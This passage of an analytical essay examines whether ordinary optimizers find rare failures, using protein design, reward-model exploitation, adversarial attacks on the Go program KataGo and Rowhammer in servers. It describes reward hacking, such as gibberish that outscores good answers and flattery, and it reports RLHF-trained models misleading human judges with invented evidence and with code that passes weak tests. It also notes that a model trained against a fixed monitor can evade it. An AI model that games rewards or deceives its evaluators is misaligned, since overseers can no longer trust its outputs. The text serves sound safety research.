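Pretorius and colleagues added protective caps to the ends of the β-solenoids, introduced a new filter, and tried again. The filter, a kind of noise test, hides a growing share of the sequence at random from ESMFold until ESMFold no longer predicts a well-defined structure. In the first round, the designs that worked had typically tolerated about 20 percentage points more hiding than those that failed. But all of the designs that worked were α-solenoids, so the test may partly have separated α-solenoids from the rest. With both changes, two of 17 β-solenoids had properties consistent with the design. Because both changes were made at once, we cannot tell which one helped.

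### Searches that succeed without a rewrite

Optimizing AlphaFold2's confidence doesn't always fail. *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* (Li, Vlachos and Bryant, 2025) used this approach to design peptides, chains of only 8 to 20 amino acids, that would stick to a chosen protein. The program ran 1,000 rounds of random mutation and kept each change that improved a score rewarding confidence and closeness to the target. A second network, AlphaFold-Multimer, then checked the results, and a simple filter removed peptides likely to be insoluble, but there was no rewriting step.

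Of 13 linear peptides that both networks favoured, five bound to the target. The best one bound about 160 times as tightly as a known binder. Li and colleagues also tested 13 peptides that scored well in the search but badly with the second network, and two of those bound. They conclude that the second network raises the success rate by a factor of 2.5. The samples are small, however, and a result at least this favourable would occur nearly one time in five even if the second network made no difference.

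A peptide of this length has far fewer possible sequences than a chain of 100 amino acids, and chemists can synthesize it directly, so it doesn't have to survive production in bacteria. These differences make the success rate hard to compare with Wicky's. Li and colleagues did not test random peptides either, so we don't know how much the search improved on chance, or how often a random peptide would have received a misleadingly good score.

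### Errors of a model and errors of the world

Nothing in the physical world malfunctioned in any of these cases. The structural programs exploited errors from a coarse mesh, and the protein programs exploited errors in a neural network. A model's errors count as part of the failure set, but I think these cases support only a limited conclusion, because none of the programs searched by experimenting on the physical system itself. They don't show that a program tuning a real power grid for low cost would happen to find the rare shock that brings it down.

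These cases are much better evidence about optimizers that maximize a simulated or learned score, as when developers train a language model against a reward model. The consequences can still be physical, because someone may build the part, as Wicky and colleagues did when they made 150 proteins.

A second objection, supported by strong evidence, is that a modest constraint often removes the problem. A small penalty eliminated the checkerboards, and rewriting the sequences raised the median protein yield about 27-fold. Wicky and colleagues also point out that rewriting takes dozens of AlphaFold2 evaluations per backbone instead of hundreds, which makes overfitting less likely. A defender of step 4 could say that optimizers find exploits only when designers let them search too freely.

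However, Step 4 contains no such condition, and these programs did have other goals. The constraints also worked only where they matched the error. ProteinMPNN rescued Wicky's designs, but it rescued the membrane proteins only after its developers changed its training data, and it didn't rescue the β-solenoids. Checking designs with more models doesn't guarantee success either. In the second round, Pretorius and colleagues chose their 17 β-solenoids from more than 17,000 capped designs that had passed checks with both AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, and 15 of the 17 still failed.

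Designers had to discover the error by some means other than the score before they could choose a suitable constraint. They can detect a checkerboard by recalculating the same design on a finer mesh, which takes only computer time, but they have to make a protein to see whether it folds.

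## Random, constrained and unconstrained search against reward models

Developers of language models also optimize against the scores of a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. An exploit here is a bad answer that the reward model rates highly. Researchers have tried random text, ordinary training and much freer searches against reward models, so we can compare what each finds.

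### How a reward model trains a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, if answer A scores D points more than answer B, a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)). A one-point lead gives a probability of 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

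The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a lossy compression of many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore get the same score.

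The usual training objective also includes the *KL penalty* described earlier, which is β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. Kwa and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to limit the damage from the reward model's errors by keeping answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where its errors should be small.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

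In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a standard test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, they compared other text with a reference answer from OpenAI's GPT-5. Their random text was 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

They also trained language models by reinforcement learning to get high scores, but changed each answer before the reward model scored it. In one version, they looked up one model's token numbers in a different model's vocabulary. In the other, they replaced each token with another according to a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary. Both changes turned fluent answers into gibberish. The table also includes their results for a second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B.

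| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Beat the reference | Qwen-based model: mean score | Beat the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained, different vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained model's response repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that 13-point lead into odds of about 500,000 to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

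The random strings give only a rough upper limit on how common such exploits are. With eight strings per prompt and no successes, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.4 percent of random strings would beat the reference. The shuffled answers averaged −18.15 before training, much worse than random tokens, yet 1.1 percent of them already beat their reference. Those few successes may come from prompts where GPT-5's answer scored badly, so they don't show that extremely high-scoring gibberish was common before training.

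The high scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated the answers from the first version and scored them again. At 1,792 tokens the average was about +7, well below the GPT-5 average, but at the full 2,048 it was above +30. The training had rewarded only complete answers, so it did not directly optimize the scores of partial ones.

### Whether this counts as targeted search

The learning algorithm received only the reward model's scores, not its gradients or internal workings. The algorithm's objective wasn't defined in terms of errors, so in that respect it was an ordinary optimizer.

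However, Zhang and colleagues designed the experiment to find errors. They set the KL penalty to zero and remapped the tokens so that almost everything the model could produce was gibberish. Any high score in that space is a mistake by the reward model, so the algorithm was searching for mistakes even though it was only set up to maximize the score.

This is evidence against step 3 of the reassuring argument, which holds that only a search aimed at failures finds rare ones. An optimizer given only a score can find them if it searches in the right region. This is weaker evidence against step 4, because nobody would shuffle a chatbot's vocabulary when training it.

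In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against the same Skywork reward model, using the same learning algorithm with the usual KL penalty and no remapping. After 600 training steps, the model's accuracy on factual questions and the confidence it expressed were still at their original levels, so its output had not become gibberish. The two experiments also used different language models and prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the remapping.

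### What an improbable string costs

Kwa and colleagues measured how much a policy would gain from such strings under a KL penalty. They used Starling 7B-alpha, another reward model, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Llama strings' scores were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of the random strings' scores was harder to classify, partly because of an outlier.

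Sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores, so the experiments also included a coordinate search, which repeatedly swaps individual tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds on strings of 133 tokens, the best string scored 2.24, compared with a base score of 0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, or a probability of about 10^−582. This is about 10 nats per token, close to the value for tokens drawn uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000.

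If a policy behaved like Llama 99 percent of the time and produced this string the other 1 percent, its divergence from Llama would be 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or about 13.35 nats. Its average score would rise by 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.019. Kwa and colleagues give 0.0257, which doesn't match their figures. For the same divergence, a policy could pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers, which would score about five standard deviations above average if the scores were normal.

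They acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. The strings they tried may also have been too short, since the gibberish in the first version of Zhang's attack scored well only at full length.

Zhang's gibberish gains far more, so a penalty might not rule it out. The shuffled-vocabulary answers scored on average 26 points higher than GPT-5's. With β at 0.02, the value Lamparth used, a 26-point gain would offset the penalty on about 1,300 nats under the standard objective. That is 0.64 nats for each of 2,048 tokens, far less than the 10 nats per token of Kwa's string. But language models soon assign high probability to a repeated phrase, so repetitive gibberish could average much less than 10 nats per token. Zhang and colleagues don't report the figure for theirs. Lamparth's training algorithm also rescales the scores and averages the penalty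 over tokens, so this estimate is rough.

Even without a penalty, ordinary training faces a second obstacle. It learns only from answers that the language model produces, and a model that writes fluent English will never produce a string with a probability of 10^−582 by chance. To reach such a string, training would have to go through intermediate answers, each likely enough to be sampled and each scoring better than the last. The coordinate search avoided this obstacle by editing strings directly, and the remapping avoided it by starting from gibberish.

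### What ordinary training finds

Ordinary training mostly finds readable exploits. Wang and colleagues describe the most common kind as exaggerating surface features that tend to go with good answers, such as length, politeness and agreement with the user.

Length is the best-documented exploit of reward models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

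*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, found that testing and correcting the reward model before training often failed to stop it from favoring longer answers. The developers had to monitor length during training and recalibrate the reward model whenever the model being trained began to exploit this bias.

Removing one exploit can also encourage another. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for length, the answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

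Flattery shows why common errors are easier to exploit than rare ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the original model agrees with the user. By the rule given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers e^(score/β) for answers that agree and answers that don't, and Z is the average multiplier for all answers.

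Suppose agreeing answers have twice the average multiplier of the others. If the original model agrees 30 percent of the time, the trained model will agree 46 percent of the time. If the original model agrees one time in a million, the trained model will agree only about twice in a million. A modest bias in the reward model therefore does real damage only through errors that the language model already makes fairly often. A high enough score can still overcome an answer's rarity, as it did for the million-to-one exploit described earlier.

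Such biases are common. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Ordinary training can also produce errors that fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Paid judges had three minutes to assess each answer and ten to assess each program. Training barely improved correctness, but the judges accepted more of the output. Among cases the models got wrong both before and after training, the share that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for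 question answering and 18 for programming. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model's reward depended on passing two simple tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests the judges wrote.

No one had asked either model to mislead people. These results contradict step 4 for exploits in general, since optimizers with other goals do reach them. But long answers, flattery and bad arguments are common before training, so the results don't show that ordinary training finds *rare* exploits.

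### How far optimization can go before it does harm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how too much optimization reduces quality. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

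The gold score rose and then fell. Under best-of-n selection, it followed the formula d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the divergence. The formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b log d in place of bd.

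Most of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty only made training stop improving sooner, much like ending the run early, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In related experiments, they had seen models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

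Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate a reward model deliberately, because the models weren't capable enough. They warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. Some AI agents now exploit the way people score their tasks, so the warning applies to existing systems.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models trained to stay closer to the original, relied more on simple features such as length.

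Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao's experiments had left open. In their theory, this gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The amount of data limits the gain because M comparisons can identify only a limited number of good answers, and further optimization can't select for quality that can't be inferred from the data.

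They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the gold model's labels had no noise, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. But for the smallest proxy, a formula based on ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well.

By the square-root formula, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent. The formula also suggests limiting divergence to about ln M, or 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons. A policy within that limit could produce Kwa's best string at most about 1 percent of the time.

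### Ordinary and targeted search on the same reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary optimization with targeted search in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. For ordinary optimization, they trained a language model against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. For targeted search, they trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored as low as possible. An attack succeeded if the target scored the resulting answer above one that human judges preferred.

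| Target reward model | Ordinary training, run too long | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

Ordinary training succeeded about as often as replacing words with synonyms, which worked 13 to 20 percent of the time. Bukharin and colleagues found that the answers from ordinary training were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The targeted search found a different weakness in each reward model. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

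Another test used a gold reward model in place of human judges and counted only answers that the target scored above average and the gold model placed near the bottom of the normal range. Ordinary training produced such answers on 1 to 3 percent of prompts. If the gold model's scores were normally distributed, about 2.5 percent of ordinary answers would score that low, so the training had hardly made serious failures more common. The targeted search succeeded on at least 93 percent of prompts. Its success rate dropped to 16 percent when it weighted the two reward models equally instead of putting more weight on a low score from the second.

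This is the best evidence here for step 3, but the two kinds of failure may be related. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 answers from the targeted search to the reward model's training data, as examples of bad answers. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded, and ordinary training could run two to three times as long before quality declined. So ordinary training may have been leading to some of the same errors, but much more slowly.

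Random tokens almost never beat a good answer because a high score required a long and specific pattern. Ordinary training found long answers, flattery and persuasive errors because the starting model already produced them. It mostly avoided gibberish because the model started out fluent, learned only from its own answers and was usually penalized for moving far from the original model. Zhang's search had none of these restrictions, but the remapping left it barely able to write a readable sentence, so it couldn't find flattery or a persuasive wrong argument.

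So a reward model's protection from its rarest exploits comes from where the search starts, how it moves and how far it may go, rather than from the optimizer not targeting failures. A developer can change all three.

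## A weakness that self-play did not remove from superhuman Go programs

The strongest support for step 3 of the reassuring argument comes from the board game Go. The best Go programs trained for years with winning as their only goal, but they did not learn to use or stop a trick that a good human player can carry out without a computer's help.

### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so much of the skill is judging which groups can survive.

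KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a *visit*. The program learns by playing against itself (*self-play*), so its opponent improves as the network does. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search preferred and its estimates match the results of the games.

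One might expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because each side profits from the other's mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training was far from this ideal, but it took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a V100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

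### Miscounting around a ring

KataGo often misjudges a group that forms a large ring, typically rating it as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. Wu suggests a reason in the comments on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The network processes the board in layers, and in each layer a point receives information only from its neighbours. It could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This would work for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, but in a ring the totals would travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the group would appear to have many more than it does.

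Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly right. In many misjudged positions, breaking the ring corrected the network's estimate, even when the stones inside were still surrounded.

Wu also estimates that vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Even then the mistake may not matter, because some rings really have enough liberties to survive, as Wu explains in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. The network therefore had little pressure to learn a harder but more accurate way of counting.

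So step 2 of the argument doesn't fit this case. Even if only one game in 10,000 contained a vulnerable ring, a million games of self-play would include about 100 such games. Self-play did reach the failure set by chance, but too rarely for the network to learn from it.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo. They used much the same learning method as KataGo's, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Early in training, it would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that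 searched more.

The first adversary made KataGo pass too early and lose on points. Finding this exploit took only 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute, but it worked only when KataGo did little or no search. A new adversary, trained against a version of KataGo with an added rule against premature passing, learned to get KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounded the ring and captured it.

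Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move, but it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the new adversary at that setting. With 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Its predicted chance of winning was typically above 99 percent until just before it lost the ring.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training this adversary took 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised this to 10 percent. The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it was not a better Go player than KataGo.

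People can use the same exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, according to *Human games*, the team's collection of these matches. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a separate program, so the weakness wasn't limited to KataGo.

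### Attempts to remove the weakness

Starting in December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play training games began from positions with rings. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against an updated KataGo, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Every attack in this table used a ring:

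| Defended program | Visits per move | Games the attacker won | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
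| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker's compute looks large only in comparison with the transformer program's, because that program had so little training. The transformer program's defeat shows that passing information between neighbouring points can't fully explain the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones because it overlooked a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The exploit worked in 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but less often when KataGo searched more.

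After the nine-round defence, the program usually beat the attackers it had trained against when it used at least 16 visits. A newly trained attacker, using 5 percent of the defended program's compute, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat it in 66 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

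When the ring attack first appeared, a participant in the Go forum discussion *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* hoped that a program could learn to fix such flaws one by one until no obvious ones remained. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their tests of the three defences, Wu later explained why this is hard. Rings vary in size, number of liberties and whether the group inside can survive, and these features combine in a huge number of ways. An attacker that finds one winning combination has little reason to look for others, so each round of attack reveals only one or two flaws.

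*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a conventional network with one that mixes in transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary succeeded 70 percent of the time against the conventional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from a million human games instead of self-play. The conventional network therefore had the weakness without self-play, which Tseng and colleagues had suspected as the cause. The probable reason is that rings are rare in human games as well. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries had defeated the earlier defences.

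KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new network plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. That alone is weak evidence that it can handle rings, since the versions that lost to the ring attack were already superhuman.

### Whether the adversary was looking for failures

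The case seems to confirm step 3, the claim that only a search for failures finds rare ones. Capturing a ring would have won games for KataGo during self-play, so this was an exploit and not just a failure. KataGo was trained with seven to ten times as much compute as the adversary but didn't learn to use the exploit. The adversary learned it through a search that researchers had designed to find weaknesses.

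Human players also missed the weakness, although many had practised against KataGo since 2019. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before. Wu had noticed some years earlier that Go programs misjudge rings, but says the adversary was the first program to aim for them automatically.

However, the adversary had the same objective as KataGo, to win at Go. That objective did not refer to rings or mistakes, and the adversary got no extra reward for winning by a larger margin. It could have won by playing better Go, but exploiting KataGo's mistakes was evidently easier to learn. Its training was ordinary optimization under the definition of targeted search used so far, so step 3 is false.

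The two aims are hard to separate in Go because one player's failure is the other's success, but they can differ in games where the players cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes attacks in a game where two partners collect coins. An attacker that aimed only to lower the shared score learned to collect no coins. Every partner then scored zero, so the scores gave no information about the partner's weaknesses. Attackers trained by methods that avoid this kind of sabotage found real weaknesses in fixed partners. So aiming purely at failure isn't always the best way to find an exploit.

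I think the second reading is right about step 3, because that step concerns what a search aims at. This doesn't show that any win-seeking program would find the exploit once its opponent stops learning, because the adversary also had access to KataGo's network, a series of weaker opponents to learn from, and designers who blocked an easier exploit. Wang and colleagues didn't test how much each of these mattered. The human players also had a nearly fixed target for three years, since the weakness survived every update, but they didn't exploit it.

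Still, exploits should be easier to learn against a fixed opponent. In self-play, the same network plays both sides. If it rates a ring as safe, it is unlikely to try to capture the ring when playing one side or to defend it when playing the other. When a trick does win often enough to matter, the network also learns from the losing side, and the trick stops working.

A frozen opponent keeps making the same mistake, so each win makes the adversary more likely to repeat the approach that worked. The adversary can then come to win most often by reaching positions that arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. It can also neglect the rest of Go, because it never has to play anyone else. A program that specialized this way in self-play would soon lose to an opponent that had learned to defend rings, just as the adversary lost to amateurs.

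### Fixed and moving targets outside Go

Training a language model against a fixed reward model resembles the adversary's situation, as does running a design program on an unchanging simulation or training an agent on a fixed set of automatic tests. In each case, the errors don't change while the optimizer makes many attempts and repeats whatever scores well. A developer should expect the optimizer to find exploits eventually if some series of small improvements leads to them.

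Self-play is more like a spam filter that learns from each week's spam, or a reward model that its developers keep retraining on the language model's latest answers. In these cases, easily found exploits tend not to last. But seeing no exploits is weak evidence that none exist. The ring weakness lasted for years in self-play, even though both sides were always trying to win, because neither side tested it.

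A system can also stop adapting to its opponents once it is released. KataGo's opponent improved along with it throughout training, but once Wu published a network, anyone could practise against a copy that never changed. Wang and colleagues note that the same is true of any trained model deployed with fixed weights. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still learning. Without such updates, a low failure rate during joint training is a poor guide to the failure rate after release. For example, a monitor trained together with the AI model it checks may catch nearly everything that model does wrong but miss much more from a later model that trains against the finished monitor.

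## Computers and AI agents in ordinary use

Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness only after they trained a program to beat it. Memory chips and language-model agents have shown weaknesses in more ordinary conditions, while servers ran standard programs and agents tried to finish their assigned tasks.

### How reading one row can change another

The main memory of most computers, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and the computer has to *activate* a row before it can read or write data there. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. A refresh restores the charge, but if a program activates a row often enough between refreshes, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip. Engineers call this effect *Rowhammer*, and it lets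 a program change data in rows that it never accessed.

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting RowHammer*, tested 1,580 chips from the three major manufacturers. They switched off the chips' protections where they could and repeatedly activated the rows on both sides of a target row, the most damaging pattern. The table shows how many times *each* of those two rows had to be activated to cause the first bit flip.

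| Type of memory | Older chips | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 69,200 | 22,400 |
| DDR4 | 17,500 | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 (low-power) | 16,800 | 4,800 |

Manufacturers increase a memory chip's capacity by making the cells smaller and packing them closer together, which also makes them easier to disturb. As a result, the number of times a row must be activated to flip a bit in a nearby row fell, but it has since levelled off. According to *From Fleet to Lab* (2026), measurements of the newer DDR5 chips have stayed between 5,000 and 12,000 activations. *GPUHammer* (2025) found a minimum of about 12,300 for a graphics card's memory. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) mentions speculation that the latest DDR5 chips fail at around 500, but the measurements don't support a figure that low.

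Random activity would practically never cause Rowhammer. A chip has several banks, each of which can have only one row open at a time. Suppose a bank has 65,536 rows and performs a million activations between refreshes, choosing a row at random each time. Each row gets about 15 activations on average, and the probability that a given row gets 20,000 is less than one in 10^50,000. An attacker easily reaches 20,000 by alternating between two rows.

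### Hammering without an attacker

Ordinary programs also access the same data repeatedly. But a processor keeps recently used data in *caches*, small fast memories of its own, so most repeated accesses never reach the memory chips. Attackers usually got round the caches with carefully crafted instructions, such as ones that clear the data from the cache after each access. Until 2022, nobody had shown that a program not designed as an attack could cause Rowhammer, and chance couldn't cause it either, so it seemed to support step 3 of the reassuring argument.

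Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues (2022), in *MOESI-prime*, found dangerous memory access rates in standard benchmarks. They attached a recording device to one memory module in a server with two Intel processors, a type that a major cloud provider uses. They ran programs including memcached, which keeps frequently requested data in memory, and terasort, which sorts large data sets, and counted how often each program activated its busiest memory row within any 64 milliseconds.

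| Program | Running on both processors | Running on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| memcached | 21,917 | 6,349 |
| terasort | 39,031 | 8,369 |
| Test program: one side writes, the other reads | over 250,000 | 129 |
| Test program: both sides write | 165,233 | 129 |

Loughlin and colleagues put the danger threshold for the most vulnerable modern chips at about 20,000 activations. Both ordinary programs passed it when run on two processors. The real maximum number of activations was probably higher, because the device could record only one of the server's many memory modules. The researchers describe this as the first hammering anyone had traced to non-malicious code.

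The cause was the *cache coherence protocol*, the rules that keep the processors' caches consistent. If two caches hold copies of the same data and one processor changes its copy, the other must not go on using the old one. The protocol therefore lets either one core write to a piece of data or any number of cores read it, but not both at once. When the two processors kept sharing data that was changing, Intel's version of the protocol went back to main memory repeatedly, for three reasons:

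- When one processor asked to read data that the other had just changed, the protocol first copied the new version to main memory. If one side kept writing and the other kept reading, this happened on every exchange.
- The server keeps a note in main memory, beside each piece of data, of whether another processor may hold a changed copy. The protocol often rewrote this note when it was already correct.
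- To save time, a processor would start reading from main memory while it was still asking the other processor for the latest copy. If the other processor had it, the result from memory was useless, but the read could still activate the row.

The first clue was that the busiest rows received more writes than reads, although programs normally read memory more than they write to it. When Loughlin and colleagues confined each program to one processor, the sharing took place inside that processor's cache and the activation rates fell sharply. They then wrote the two test programs to isolate the causes.

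The experiment measured how often the programs activated rows, not whether any data changed, so it doesn't show that any bits flipped. The programs' counts also aren't directly comparable with the threshold. A threshold of 20,000 corresponds to 10,000 activations of each of two rows, one on either side of the victim row, as in Kim's tests of DDR4. The programs' counts are for a single row, and hammering from one side is less damaging. The 21,917 activations by memcached might therefore be harmless even on a vulnerable chip, though terasort's rate is more likely to flip bits.

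Servers can also correct some errors, and many memory chips detect rows under attack and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Loughlin and colleagues think these early refreshes could cope with the one or two busy rows they saw in each benchmark. Published attacks overwhelm this defence by hammering as few as three rows at once, and several ordinary programs on a shared server might do the same by accident. *Loaded Dice* (2026) mentions in passing that people have observed bit flips under benign workloads. But when Loughlin and colleagues wrote, cloud providers could not tell whether Rowhammer had caused any of the data corruption in their servers.

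### Optimization or ordinary structure

In the terms used for the cat pictures, the hammering is a failure but not an exploit, because nothing in the tuning process favoured designs or programs that activated a row more often. One could argue that optimization still found this failure, since engineers had tuned the protocol for speed and included the early reads from memory for that purpose. But the extra activations brought almost no benefit. Loughlin and colleagues designed a protocol without most of them and simulated it on 23 standard programs. Compared with an Intel-style protocol, it cut the highest activation rates by 71 to 77 percent on average and changed average speed by less than 1 percent.

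I think a better explanation is that ordinary computing has a structure that random noise lacks. Programs pass the same few pieces of data back and forth, and the protocol turned these exchanges into repeated activations of the same rows. The set of activation patterns that cause failures also grew as manufacturers packed the cells more tightly. Older DDR3 chips could withstand about 138,000 activations in total, so terasort's 39,031 would have been harmless on them, but the same program became a risk on denser chips.

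This is evidence against using random tests to predict failures in ordinary use, even when no optimizer is involved. Random accesses have practically no chance of causing a failure, but recordings of accesses by real servers, the shortest lasting about ten seconds, showed two programs above the danger threshold. Step 1 of the reassuring argument could refer to either distribution of accesses.

The industry's latest defence counts the activations of every memory row. As *PRACtical* (2025) describes, the DDR5 standard now includes these counters and a signal that the chip can send when a count gets too high. The counters work the same way whether the activations come from an attacker or a sorting program.

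### Agents that take shortcuts

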